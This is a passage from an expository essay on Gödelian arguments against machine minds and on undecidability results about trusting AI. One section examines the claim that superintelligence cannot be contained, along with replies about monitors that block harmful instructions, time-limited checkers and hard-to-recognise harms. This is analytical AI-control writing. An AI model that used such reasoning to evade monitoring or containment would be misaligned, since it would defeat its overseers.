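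Lucas needed the mechanist to vouch for the machine's consistency. Penrose's revision relies instead on the mathematician's confidence in her own soundness. If she is sound and she is F, then F is sound, however complicated it is.

Chalmers stated the supposition as "I know that I am F". On that reading, the argument shows that nobody could know which system they are, even by studying the brain. That result would still trouble a mechanist. Penrose insisted that "I am F" is enough. On his view, the argument therefore rules out our being any system that people could come to know, whether or not they believed they were that system.

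Chalmers remarked that the argument seems to reach its conclusion by magic, and that one is tempted to ask why F couldn't reason the same way. Suppose a robot runs F and someone shows it the code. The robot trusts its own reasoning, goes through the seven steps and concludes that it is not F. That conclusion is false, so some step must fail for the robot. A person who goes through the same steps needs a reason to think that none of them fails for people.

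### Complete trust in oneself

Chalmers found the fault in the second step, where the mathematician claims to know that she is sound. He credited the central idea to Daryl McCullough, another of Penrose's commentators, who had adapted it from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb. It applies to any reasoner who knows elementary arithmetic, including a person, a computer, or a being with uncomputable powers. Write B(A) for "I believe A", where believing means being unassailably certain. Chalmers assumed that:

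- if the reasoner can assert A, it can also assert B(A);
- it knows that it can draw simple inferences, so that if it believes A and believes "if A then C", it believes C;
- it knows that whenever it believes A, it believes that it believes A;
- it asserts that it does not believe any contradiction.

Gödel's coding technique then supplies a sentence S for which the reasoner can prove this equivalence:

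S if and only if not B(S).

If the reasoner believed S, it would believe that it believes S. By the equivalence, it would also believe that it does not believe S, so it would believe a contradiction. The reasoner can work this out, and it is certain that it believes no contradiction, so it concludes that it does not believe S. That conclusion is equivalent to S, so the reasoner has proved S and can assert that it believes S, which contradicts its conclusion.

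This proof does not involve programs or formal systems. Penrose blamed his contradiction on the supposition "I am F", but a similar contradiction follows from the reasoner's certainty of its own soundness, without that supposition. Chalmers concluded that people may well be sound but cannot know it unassailably. A mathematician who is only very confident that she is consistent avoids the contradiction. But then she is only very confident that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true, and a machine can be very confident of that too.

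Penrose found this conclusion hard to accept, because the whole purpose of a mathematical proof is to produce belief, and mathematicians do trust their methods of proof. He replied that self-trust leads to contradiction only if the reasoner may assert statements of every kind. He imagined an oracle that asserts all the true P-sentences and only those. The oracle may privately note that everything it asserts is true. This leads to no contradiction, because in the oracle's case S is not a P-sentence, so the oracle never has to assert it.

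This shows that some reasoners can trust themselves completely without contradiction, but the oracle is not a machine. A program could list everything a machine asserts, which makes the machine's version of S a P-sentence, and the contradiction returns. So no machine can be both right about P-sentences and certain, in the sense the argument requires, that it is right. Penrose infers that mathematicians are not machines, while a mechanist infers that mathematicians lack that kind of certainty about themselves, however trustworthy they are on ordinary theorems. Logic alone cannot settle which inference is correct. Penrose would need separate evidence that human mathematics is free of error in principle, and that people know this as surely as they know a theorem.

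The AI researchers Ford, Hayes and LaForte (1999) reached similar conclusions in *Why Gödel's theorem cannot refute computationalism*. According to Charlesworth's summary in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence* (2014), they held that a generally intelligent agent could well be unsound or even inconsistent. They also objected to arguments that use the idea of "the method mathematicians use to correctly decide problems" as a step in deciding a problem. Such reasoning can become incoherent in the same way as the liar paradox, "this statement is untrue".

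### Gödel's disjunction

Gödel himself drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas or Penrose. In his Gibbs lecture to the American Mathematical Society in 1951, he argued that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", even within pure mathematics, or there are *absolutely unsolvable* problems of a certain arithmetical kind. By absolutely unsolvable he meant that no proof the human mind can conceive would settle them. The problems are about *diophantine equations*, which are polynomial equations that one tries to solve in whole numbers. One such problem is whether three cubes, positive or negative, can add up to 42. (They can, as mathematicians found in 2019 with a great deal of computing.)

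Let K be the set of arithmetical statements that an idealised mathematician with unlimited time, memory and attention could come to know, and assume that they are all true. If no machine can list K, the first half of Gödel's disjunction holds. If some machine can, then by Gödel's theorem some true statement is missing from the list. Its negation is false, so that is missing too. In that case nobody could ever prove or disprove the statement, and the second half holds. Both halves may be true together.

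Gödel's own opinion was closer to Lucas's. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem and the Anti-Mechanist Argument* (Cheng, 2019) reports that he believed the mind is not a machine and that people can in principle settle every arithmetical question. But he admitted that he had no convincing argument for either belief, and he claimed to have established only the disjunction. Establishing it did not require anyone to examine a machine and recognise that it is consistent. A mechanist can accept the disjunction by granting that some arithmetical problems are too hard for people, even idealised ones. People would then be in the same position as machines, each of which has problems it cannot solve.

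### Being a machine without knowing which one

Logicians have since made this reasoning precise. Cheng, summarising work by Peter Koellner and others, describes a formal theory that extends arithmetic with a symbol for what the idealised mathematician can know. The theory assumes that she knows the logical consequences of what she knows, that she knows only truths, and that when she knows something, she knows that she knows it. The symbol is set up so that nobody can use it to build a sentence like S, which prevents Chalmers's contradiction. In the 1980s, William Reinhardt proved Gödel's disjunction within this theory after adding some standard axioms about truth.

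One can then ask which forms of mechanism the theory allows:

| Claim | Result |
|---|---|
| Some machine produces exactly what she can know. | Consistent with the theory (Reinhardt) |
| She knows that some machine does. | Consistent with the theory (Timothy Carlson, 2000) |
| There is a particular machine that she knows to be the one. | Contradicts the theory (Reinhardt) |

The last two claims sound alike, but they differ in the same way that knowing one of the guests is the thief differs from knowing which guest it is. A detective may know the first without knowing the second.

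To see why the last claim fails, suppose the mathematician knew that her knowledge was exactly the output of machine M. She knows that everything she can know is true, so she would know that M's output is consistent. But M's output is all the arithmetic she can know, and by Gödel's second theorem that output does not include the statement that it is consistent. So she cannot know that she is M. This does not prevent her from being M, or from knowing that she is a machine without knowing which one.

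"Know" here means know with mathematical certainty. The theorem does not prevent a neuroscientist from finding excellent evidence that her brain runs a particular program. Chalmers made a related point about Penrose's first argument: what people learn by perception goes beyond the resources of F, so F could even learn from outside that F is consistent. A robot might watch an engineer copy a program into its memory and reasonably conclude that it runs that program. If it also had good reason to think the program was consistent, it would have good reason to believe the program's Gödel sentence. This would not contradict the theorem, because the robot would have a well-supported belief rather than a proof.

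These results do not settle Penrose's second argument, because the theory uses a *typed* notion of truth, which applies only to statements that do not mention truth. Penrose's mathematician has to judge the soundness of a system that can also reason about soundness. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, found that the argument needs *type-free* notions of truth and provability, which have no such restriction, and set out DTK, a consistent system that has them. Cheng reports that Gödel's disjunction is provable in DTK but that Penrose's argument fails there. DTK neither proves nor refutes either half of the disjunction, even when each half is restricted to arithmetic. Koellner suggested that the two halves may be absolutely undecidable.

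Logicians do not agree on the right theory of type-free truth, so the argument might fare better in another system. But the other attempts have not gone well for Penrose. Shapiro argues in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose's new argument* that the argument seems to use unrestricted notions of truth and knowability, in which case its premises are inconsistent. The usual restrictions either invalidate the reasoning or bring in further presuppositions. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* contains a proof that no consistent theory allows a straightforward version of the argument. It also describes a theory in which Penrose's general strategy succeeds, but only because of a feature that the paper calls pathological.

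### Perfect consistency and real mathematicians

The mathematician discussed so far has been idealised. In *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), the computer scientist Arthur Charlesworth argues that Gödel's theorem does not apply to real people, because applying it requires assuming that they never contradict themselves and that they reason only by formal rules. Psychologists have found plenty of evidence against both assumptions. In some experiments on estimating magnitudes, for example, a third of the participants gave answers that were wrong by roughly 30,000 per cent. The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird's experiments suggest that people usually reason by imagining how things might be rather than by manipulating the logical form of sentences.

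The experiments on magnitudes have little to do with careful proof, but Charlesworth also points out that Turing, Gödel and Einstein all made mathematical errors in their research. He compares mathematics to chess. The rules of chess guarantee that two pieces never occupy the same square, but not that the players avoid mistakes. Similarly, one can be confident that Peano arithmetic is consistent without thinking that the people who use it are consistent too.

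Gödel's theorem does not apply approximately to people who are nearly consistent. A single contradiction is enough to free a formal system from the theorem's limit, because the system then proves everything. Many other theorems do hold approximately when their conditions are nearly met. For example, if a planet's orbit is almost a circle, the formula for the circumference of a circle gives almost the right length.

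Penrose accepted that mathematicians often make mistakes, but replied that the mistakes are correctable and that his argument concerns what people can establish in principle. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any flat map, and Percy Heawood found the flaw 11 years later. Penrose noted that Kempe's attempt still supplied an important ingredient of the successful proof in 1976. Penrose's own book *Shadows of the Mind* also contained mistakes. In *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, the logician Feferman (1995) listed several technical errors, including the claim that a consistent system always stays consistent when its Gödel sentence is added. Penrose agreed with the corrections, and Feferman did not think that the errors by themselves undermined the book's main conclusions.

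The ability to correct mistakes does not show that correction would end in perfect soundness, or that anyone could know it would. Machines can correct their mistakes too, so comparing an idealised person with an unidealised machine would create a difference that may not exist between real people and real machines.

Penrose warned that if mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound, "the whole edifice of scientific understanding" would collapse. Feferman's review, written before Penrose's reply, contains a good answer to this. Logicians have shown that most everyday mathematics needs only fairly weak axioms, and it appears that all the mathematics used in science can be carried out in a system whose consistency reduces to that of Peano arithmetic. A contradiction in the more speculative parts of set theory would therefore not undermine physics. Feferman himself found a computational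 model of the mind extremely implausible, but he wrote that Penrose's argument did nothing to strengthen that opinion.

Charlesworth has tried to preserve part of Gödel's disjunction without assuming that anyone is infallible. He argues that either human cognition is not computational, or people have a blind spot that prevents them from fully understanding their own cognition, or both. This applies to individuals, groups, and any other real entity. His earlier Comprehensibility Theorem also applies equally to artificial and human agents. Roughly, if an agent can correctly deduce certain facts about the correctness of a piece of software, it can also deduce that the software lacks the agent's own ability to solve halting problems.

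### Non-computable physics in the brain

Unlike most people who argue that minds are not machines, Penrose says what he thinks the brain does that a computer couldn't. If he were right, he would have found a real difference between people and computers. He holds that present-day physics is incomplete and that the missing part, which would connect quantum theory with gravity, involves processes that no computer can simulate. He suggests that the brain uses these processes in *microtubules*, protein tubes inside cells, including nerve cells.

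This would explain how people escape Gödel's theorem only if nature contained non-computable processes, those processes affected how nerve cells behave, and the effect was that people got the right answers to mathematical questions. The last condition is needed because, as the earlier example of coin tosses showed, a process can be non-computable without helping anyone get the right answers.

The evidence for all this is poor. Nobody has found a physical process that reliably answers questions no program could answer. Ordinary quantum mechanics would not be enough, since a quantum computer cannot solve the halting problem, though it may be faster than a Turing machine at some tasks. Even firm evidence of quantum effects in microtubules would therefore not support the main claim. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes objections Stanley Klein raised in the 1990s. He doubted that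 there would be such effects on nerve cells, because the brain is warm and its proteins can vibrate in an enormous number of ways. He added that Penrose had not identified any change in the connections between nerve cells that only quantum processes could cause.

Penrose's main reason for expecting new physics in the brain was the Gödelian argument, although he says he had others. Without that argument, as Chalmers observed, readers have little reason to accept the proposal. Penrose also hoped the new physics would help explain consciousness, but Chalmers could not see why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience any more than computation should. If brains use non-computable physics, engineers might one day build devices that use it too. The limit would then apply to digital computers but not to artificial minds in general.

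### What machines have proved

In a 1995 review, Feferman agreed with Penrose on one point. Mathematicians find proofs using heuristics, insight and inspiration, not by mechanically generating every possible derivation until one reaches the desired theorem. Feferman wrote that machines cannot share this aspect of mathematical thought with us.

As a claim about what machines can do, this is out of date. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's AI, Claude, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as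 correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). The proof was a joint effort, and Alpöge guided the approach for much of the way, but he said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes him in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

Less than two weeks later, Anthropic posted a paper that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026) that an internal model found the argument, which proof checkers then confirmed. Enumerating derivations by brute force could not have produced either proof in a realistic time. Anyone who still says that the models lack understanding must mean something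 other than the ability to find deep proofs.

These results also weaken Penrose's claim that it is hard to see how anyone could deliberately build an algorithm capable of subtle mathematics. They do not provide an example of the perfectly sound algorithm he had in mind, because nobody has shown that Claude is sound. Mathematicians trust the proof of the Riemann hypothesis because Lean checked it. Human proofs also benefit from computer checking. The company Axiom Math used AI agents to produce a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Its *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) reports that the work exposed errors in the published arguments, most of them minor.

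The Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a P-sentence, because one can write a program that would stop exactly if the hypothesis were false. So Claude helped to prove a truth of the kind that Penrose's arguments concern, after people had failed to do so for 167 years. Yet Penrose could accept the proof without changing his mind. Lean's rules form a formal system, and if that system is consistent, it has a Gödel sentence that cannot be proved in Lean. The Riemann hypothesis can be proved in Lean, so it is not one of the truths that Gödel's theorem shows the system cannot prove.

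## Undecidability and the trustworthiness of AI

Penrose's arguments were about programs that never stop. Engineers care about similar claims, for example that the software controlling an airlock never opens both doors at once. Testing can't fully establish such a claim, because a program that has behaved well for a year may still misbehave tomorrow. A proof would be better, but according to a popular argument nobody can have one for AI:

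1. An AI system is a computer program.
2. By Rice's theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will ever do harm.
3. So nobody can verify that an AI system is safe.
4. So no AI system deserves trust.

The first two steps are fine, provided "harm" has a precise meaning. The third does not follow from them, because a method that fails on some programs may still work on the one you want to check. The fourth is doubtful, since people trust each other and many other things that nobody has verified in this sense.

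### The proof that superintelligence cannot be contained

The best-known version, *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021), considers a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any person. It treats the AI as a program R whose input describes the state of the world. Containing R, as the paper defines it, means blocking it whenever running it would harm people and allowing it otherwise. This requires a procedure, Harm, that always finishes and correctly decides whether running a given program on a given input harms people. The proof that no such procedure exists works like the earlier proof of Rice's theorem. For any program p, one can write a second program that runs p in isolation and then harms people if p stops. The second program does harm exactly when p stops, so Harm could be used to solve the halting problem.

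Alfonseca and his colleagues assumed that a superintelligence could run any program, and concluded that no single algorithm can contain it in every case. Many people learned of the result from announcements such as the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*. Alfonseca was more cautious, explaining in Synced's *Will Humans Be Able to Control Superintelligent AI?* (2021) that a superintelligence "can be controlled in some cases, but not all". Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is pessimistic about containing powerful systems, notes that the proof works "only for arbitrary programs".

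People can run any program too. Alfonseca and colleagues quote Turing's remark that a disciplined man with paper, pencil and rubber "is in effect a universal machine". Such a man could resolve to work through program p by hand and to poison the town's reservoir if it ever stops. Whether he does it depends on whether p stops, so no procedure can correctly decide, for every man of this kind, whether he is dangerous. (He would need unlimited time and paper, but the theorem allows the computer unlimited time and memory.) Parents can still trust a babysitter, because they only need to know about that person, which they can learn from references, and don't need a method that works for every possible person.

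Alfonseca himself made the comparison, telling Synced that an AI as intelligent as people would be equivalent to a human being, and that one could then ask whether it is possible to control a human being in all circumstances. People can't always be controlled, and societies manage with locks, supervision and police.

Alfonseca and colleagues also concluded from Rice's theorem that people may not know when a superintelligence has arrived, because being superintelligent is a property of what a program does. By that reasoning, nobody could find out that a chess program plays well, yet people can find this out by playing against it.

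They accept that the theorem covers ordinary software. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't lead to a nuclear war, yet people are rightly confident that it won't. They doubt that such confidence would be justified for a superintelligence, which could adapt in ways that are hard to foresee. They may well be right, but this is a judgement about what such a system would be like, which they grant computability theory cannot settle.

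### Programs that people have proved correct

In *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge point out that a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then ends is easy to predict, even though no procedure predicts every program.

People have also proved properties of much larger programs. The reply mentions an operating system that researchers proved to be correctly implemented. The best-known example is probably seL4, a kernel (the core of an operating system). CompCert, a compiler that translates C programs into machine code, has a proof that the translation preserves what the program does. People designed both with a proof in mind, and a computer checked the proofs. Rice's theorem did not prevent this, because they did not need a method that works on every program.

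Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this reply, arguing that those techniques suit only highly restricted programs, such as train schedulers, whereas a superintelligence could run any program. Their argument is better than it may seem, because if a single program can run every other program and then do harm, no procedure can decide for every input whether it will do harm. The Cambridge researchers answered that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines, and that a clever system would have little reason to run them.

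Another answer is that a system can block a harmful action without predicting it. An operating system runs arbitrary programs, and nobody can always predict which files they will try to open. We can still prove that none of them can read another user's files, because the system checks every request to open a file. Likewise, the harmful operation in the containment proof is an explicit instruction in the programming language, so a monitor could run the program and stop it when it reached that instruction.

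Outside the proof, harmful acts aren't labelled. An AI might talk someone into a terrible decision using ordinary sentences, and nobody knows how to write a filter that would recognise every such case. This is a serious obstacle to verifying AI, but the problem is one of defining and recognising harm, which is also hard for a human supervisor.

Iyad Rahwan, another co-author of the paper, told Synced that a containment algorithm might get stuck, leaving people unsure whether it was still analysing the threat or had already stopped the AI. A deadline solves this problem if any program that the checker has not proved harmless within, say, an hour is blocked. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded that even in the best case there will be some small error rate in deciding whether a machine is harmful. But a sound checker that blocks whatever it cannot prove harmless can err only by blocking harmless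 programs. It would be useless if it blocked nearly everything, and the theorem does not estimate how often it would block harmless programs.

Their example of a hard problem has since become easier. The *busy beaver* problem is to find the Turing machine with a given number of states that writes the most symbols or, in another version, runs for the most steps before stopping. Every machine starts on a blank tape, and machines that never stop don't count. In 2021 the answer was known only for machines with fewer than five states, and about 40 five-state machines were unresolved.

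*Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) proves that a five-state Turing machine with two symbols, started on a blank tape, either stops within 47,176,870 steps or never stops. You can find out which by running the machine for that many steps. The proof decides whether each of 181,385,789 machines stops, and the proof assistant Coq checked it. So a problem with no general solution may have a complete solution for the cases someone cares about. Alfonseca and colleagues were still right that the methods must grow more complicated without limit as the number of states increases. One six-state machine runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before it stops.

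This does not mean that anyone can verify a present-day language model. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers set by training, and nobody has a precise specification of "harmless" to check it against. CSER's reply also warns that AI systems may be too complex to predict in practice, and calls this a great potential source of risk.

### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, made trust itself part of a theorem. They consider a system that receives an instance of some task and either answers it or abstains. They define three properties:

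- The system is *accurate* if every answer it gives is correct. It may abstain whenever it likes. If it is randomised, any answer that it has some chance of giving must be correct.
- It is *trusted* by a group of people if all of them assume that it is accurate. They may have a proof, a long record of tests, or no good reason at all.
- It is *human-level* if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to an instance, the system has some chance of solving that instance too.

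Accuracy and trust are separate properties, since people can distrust an accurate system or trust an inaccurate one. Panigrahy and Sharan proved that no system can be accurate, trusted and generally intelligent, which they define as always matching or exceeding human capability.

Their main task is checking programs. They call a program *well-behaved* if it stops on every input, and the system, A, outputs "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know". Suppose first that A is not randomised and always finishes. Write a program Q that does the following:

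Run A on the text of Q. If A outputs "well-behaved", loop forever. Otherwise, stop.

Q resembles the contrarian program in the proof about halting, except that A can abstain. If A is accurate, it does not output "well-behaved" for Q, because Q would then loop forever and the output would be false. So A outputs something else, Q stops, and Q is therefore well-behaved. "Not well-behaved" would also be false, so A has to abstain. Anyone who trusts A can follow these steps to conclude that Q is well-behaved. They have then solved an instance that A cannot solve, so A is not human-level.

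If A sometimes runs forever, Q could too. In their full proof, Panigrahy and Sharan avoid this by using a program that checks a record of a run of A instead of running A. Its inputs are a program P and a *trace* t, which is supposed to record every step of a run of A on P. If t is not a genuine record of a possible run, or the run does not end with the output "well-behaved", the program stops at once. Otherwise it runs P on (P, t) and outputs the result with "Not" in front.

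The first lemma is that if A is accurate, this program is well-behaved, because checking a finite record takes finite time and the program runs P only when A has certified that P stops on every input.

The second lemma is that A can never output "well-behaved" for this program. If some possible run of A did, then the program, given its own text and the trace of that run, would have to output "Not" followed by its own output, which no program can do. Panigrahy and Sharan don't require A to be accurate in this lemma, but they need to, because with an inaccurate A the program could call itself forever and output nothing. The theorem is unaffected because it already assumes accuracy.

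The construction also works for harm. A program can run A to test whether the program itself is harmless, then do something harmful if A outputs "harmless" and something harmless otherwise. If A is accurate, always finishes and does no harm itself, the program is harmless but A cannot output "harmless". Panigrahy and Sharan extend the result to planning by treating each stage of a computation as a position in a puzzle and the stopped state as the goal. A must then abstain on some puzzles even though a short proof shows that they cannot be solved.

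The difficulty remains when there is a time limit, even though whether a program stops within a billion steps can be computed by running it for that long. Panigrahy and Sharan describe a program that runs A to determine whether the program itself stops within T steps. If A outputs that it does not, the program stops; otherwise it loops forever. If A gave that output quickly, it would be wrong, because the program would then stop before the deadline. So if A is accurate and takes at most T − c steps, where c is a small constant, it must abstain. Someone who trusts A can prove in a few lines that the program does not stop in time. A can still reach the right answer by using all T steps, but it cannot use this short proof to answer sooner.

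They also replaced accuracy with a form of calibration. A's output may vary from run to run, and the share of runs on which it outputs "halts" is treated as its confidence. If A ever outputs "halts" for a program, that confidence must be within 0.25 of the program's real probability of halting. The counterexample is a program that repeatedly runs A on its own code until it can tell whether A outputs "halts" more or less than half the time. It then loops forever if the answer is more and stops if the answer is less, with at most a 1 per cent chance of getting the comparison wrong. Any confidence above a half is therefore far too high, and any positive confidence below a half is far too low. A confidence of exactly a half is also too high, because the program will probably keep running A forever. A calibrated A can therefore never output "halts" for this program, although the program halts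 with a probability of at least 0.99.

Calibration in the ordinary sense is much less demanding, because it is measured over many cases. If it rains on 70 per cent of the days for which a forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance of rain, those forecasts are calibrated, even if one of them was badly off. A single contrived program would hardly affect A's calibration in this sense.

### Who can solve the instance?

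Suppose Alice never makes a false prediction and her colleagues trust her completely. Bob controls a lamp. If Alice predicts at noon that the lamp will be on at one o'clock, Bob will leave it off, and otherwise he will switch it on. Her colleagues can work out that Alice will not make this prediction, because it would be false, so the lamp will be on. Alice cannot predict this herself. So by these definitions, an accurate and trusted person is not a human-level reasoner either.

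Alice understands the situation, and she may know that the lamp will be on as long as she keeps it to herself. Her colleagues can announce it only because Bob reacts to Alice's predictions and not to theirs. If he reacted to Carol's instead, Alice could predict whether the lamp will be on and Carol couldn't.

A second machine, B, can do what Alice's colleagues do if it is given the premise that A is accurate. B can then derive in a few lines that Q is well-behaved, and it can safely output this because Q runs A and not B. The gap in the theorem is therefore between the truster and the trusted, and either can be a person or a machine. Lucas needed the mechanist to assure him that the machine was consistent. Here the definition of trust supplies the corresponding premise, and B can use it as well as a person can.

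Panigrahy and Sharan point out that training a new version of A to handle Q doesn't solve the problem, since the new version will have a troublesome program of its own. B has one too. The same problem arises for people, because Bob can build a new lamp for each of Alice's colleagues.

The human solution assumes that A is accurate. If it isn't, someone who trusts A may "prove" that Q stops when Q actually loops forever. The definitions also have the odd consequence that A can stop being human-level without changing. Suppose that on Monday nobody trusts A and nobody has another way of proving that Q stops. A may then be human-level. If an engineer decides to trust A on Tuesday, and A is accurate, then A is no longer human-level.

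The standard for being human-level is also very high, because the system has to match every human on every instance that any of them can provably solve. No individual does this. An aerospace engineer who can check flight software, for example, may be unable to follow a number theorist's proofs. Panigrahy and Sharan compare their result to a supposedly human-level system that struggles with chess positions most players find easy. Struggling with those positions would be a sign of missing ability, but Alice's silence about the lamp is not.

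Real people and present AI systems don't satisfy the accuracy premise either, so the theorem puts no limit on what they can solve. A surgeon who makes one wrong decision in ten thousand is not accurate in this sense, and neither is a language model that occasionally gets something wrong.

Panigrahy and Sharan are careful not to claim that people reason better than AI in general. They mention the long history of research on human error and distinguish their result from those of Lucas and Penrose. They also acknowledge that it is a worst-case result, that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting instances, and that looser definitions might allow a system to have all three properties. More speculatively, they suggest that programs which call the AI examining them may become less unusual as AI becomes more general. This seems plausible, since a company might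 well ask a model to review software that uses the same model. But few such programs will be written to do the opposite of what the model predicts, and "don't know" is a good answer for those that are.

### The consistent reasoning paradox

In *On the consistent reasoning paradox of intelligence and optimal trust in AI* (2024), Bastounis, Campodonico and colleagues argue that an AI with human-like intelligence must also have human-like fallibility. But they claim that people can deal with this fallibility in a way that the chatbots of 2024 could not.

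The paper uses *consistent reasoning* to mean answering a problem correctly however someone words it. If Lisa is 179 cm tall and John is 178 cm, the correct answer is that Lisa is taller, whichever of them the question mentions first. The paper's main example is a patient who needs a total dose of 1 in the shortest possible time from two treatments, which deliver a₁ and a₂ per second. She should use only the faster treatment. If the rates are 1/10 and 1/2, she should have the second treatment for two seconds. If the rates are equal, any split is correct.

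A question can also describe a rate indirectly, by giving a program that computes it to any desired precision. Many programs describe the same number, just as 1 and 0.999… are two ways of writing the same number, so each problem can be stated in many equivalent ways. An AI that only has to accept one description of each problem can always be right. It could calculate both rates more and more precisely until it can tell them apart, and its programmer could store the answer to the one problem in the collection where the rates are equal.

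An AI that accepts every description cannot recognise all the ways of describing equal rates, so it cannot tell how long to keep comparing. If it must always answer, it has to choose a treatment at some point. Someone with access to its code can write programs for the two rates that run that code on this very question and give equal values until the AI chooses. The programs then make the other treatment faster by an amount too small for the AI to have noticed. Bastounis and colleagues also use the AI's own code to build questions that it fails, and they show that in the programming language MATLAB such a question need be at most about 3,300 characters longer than the code.

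They also proved that no checker, even a randomised one, can beat a coin toss at detecting these mistakes on every input. They conclude that a human-level AI "cannot be 'almost sure'" that it is right. This makes the result sound worse than it is, because a checker could be right on 99.9 per cent of the questions people ask and still do no better than chance on a few questions designed to defeat it.

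Bastounis and colleagues' solution is an AI that can say "I don't know". Within a time limit, it either produces a correct answer with a proof or gives up. For any problem in the collection with a single correct answer, it succeeds if the limit is long enough. When the rates are equal, it always gives up. They write that people deal with the paradox in the same way, by trying for a while and then giving up.

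So what matters is whether a reasoner may abstain. Bastounis and colleagues agree that a person who answered every question would inevitably be wrong sometimes. Their AI that gives up is a computer program, so programs can abstain too. Their criticism of the chatbots they tested was fair, because GPT-4o, Gemini Advanced and Claude all gave wrong answers to some versions of the treatment problem. But those models are now several generations old. A system that searches for a proof, submits it to Lean and reports failure when time runs out does for mathematics roughly what Bastounis and colleagues recommend, and current models are good enough at finding proofs to make this useful. People fall short of the paper's standard of trustworthiness, which is never to answer incorrectly, because they often say "I know" and turn out to be wrong.

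Bastounis and colleagues also claim that humans and AIs differ in the length of question they can handle. In their example, a person is shown a string such as 000…01 in a scrolling window and asked for the last digit. The person will scroll to the end and answer correctly, however long the string is, whereas an AI with a maximum input length will fail if the string exceeds it. The paper uses this to argue that a human-level AI must accept questions of any length, including those that contain its own code. But the person skips nearly the whole string, and a program that can jump to the end of a file can do that too. If the task were to count ones scattered through the string, nobody would live long enough to finish if the string were long enough.

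### Theorems that also apply to people

Some recent authors acknowledge that people share the limits they describe. Buono (2026), in *A Non-Formulable Theorem*, argues that every consistent and sufficiently expressive finite system of rules has a truth about its own limits that it cannot derive. He applies this to language models, including those combined with a proof checker. He calls the objection that people are finite too "correct in its essential spirit". Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, concludes that AI systems are "ultimately limited in ways similar to humans", but adds that these systems may still prove things that nobody has yet been able to prove.

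Buono thinks the theorem is still useful because it shows that the limit does not depend on a model's architecture or training, and that adding a proof checker does not remove it. This would correct someone who hoped that a good enough model and checker would eventually settle every question in arithmetic, but Gödel's theorem already rules that out for any consistent checker with fixed rules. Gödel's theorem is also a safer basis for the claim than Buono's draft, which states that a program can always decide what such a system can derive. That statement contradicts the results of Church and Turing for systems as expressive as the ones he has in mind.

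Buono also warns that an attacker might use a statement that the system's checker can neither prove nor refute to make the system fail, run forever or produce incorrect results. Such a statement does not lead to an incorrect result by itself, because the checker never certifies it. But it could make the system run forever, so the system needs a time limit, as does a mathematician working on a problem that may have no solution.

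## Proofs that language models must hallucinate

The mathematics that limits checkers has also led many people to conclude that language models will always *hallucinate*, or present some false or unsupported statements as fact. The best-known proof uses a construction much like the contrarian program in the halting theorem. Others draw on statistics or economics, and they differ a good deal in their assumptions and in whether they also apply to people.

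### A truth defined to disagree

In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) treat a language model as a computable function that takes one string of characters and returns another. They assume a *ground truth* function f that gives the one correct output for every input. They define a model as hallucinating if, at every stage of its training, its output differs from f's on at least one input.

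This definition of hallucination is much wider than the ordinary one. The function f can be any computable function, including one that has nothing to do with facts. Even "I don't know" counts as a hallucination if f gives a different output.

The proof goes as follows:

- Take any collection of models that a program can list. Each model has many states: untrained, trained on one example, trained on two, and so on. Put all the states of all the models into a single list.
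- List all possible questions too.
- Draw a table with a row for each state and a column for each question, and fill in the answers.
- Go down the diagonal, and let f's answer to each question be something other than the answer found there.

With three states and three questions, the table might begin like this:

| | What is 2 + 2? | What is the capital of France? | Which planet is closest to the Sun? |
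|---|---|---|---|
| State 0 | **4** | Paris | Mercury |
| State 1 | 4 | **Paris** | Mars |
| State 2 | 22 | Rome | **Mercury** |
| "Truth" f | 5 | Lyon | Venus |

State 0 answers the first question differently from f, state 1 the second, and so on for every state in the list. More training doesn't help, because every trained state has its own row. The definition of f isn't circular, even though the models are trained on f, because the state in a given row has been trained only on answers from earlier columns. A program can compute f by running the relevant state and changing its answer.

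To make each state wrong infinitely often, Xu and colleagues choose f's answer to each question so that it differs from the answers of all states whose number is no higher than the question's. State 5 is then wrong about question 5 and every later question.

But state 0 answered all three questions correctly. It "hallucinates" only because f makes 2 + 2 equal 5, Lyon the capital of France and Venus the planet closest to the Sun. Xu and colleagues argue that real models must hallucinate too because their formal world is part of the real world. This does not follow, because the proof shows only that a model would be wrong if f were the truth, and the capital of France does not depend on what a model outputs.

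For every model there is a computable truth that it gets wrong, but, as with the halting theorem, this doesn't mean there is one that every model gets wrong. If f is computable, some program computes it without error.

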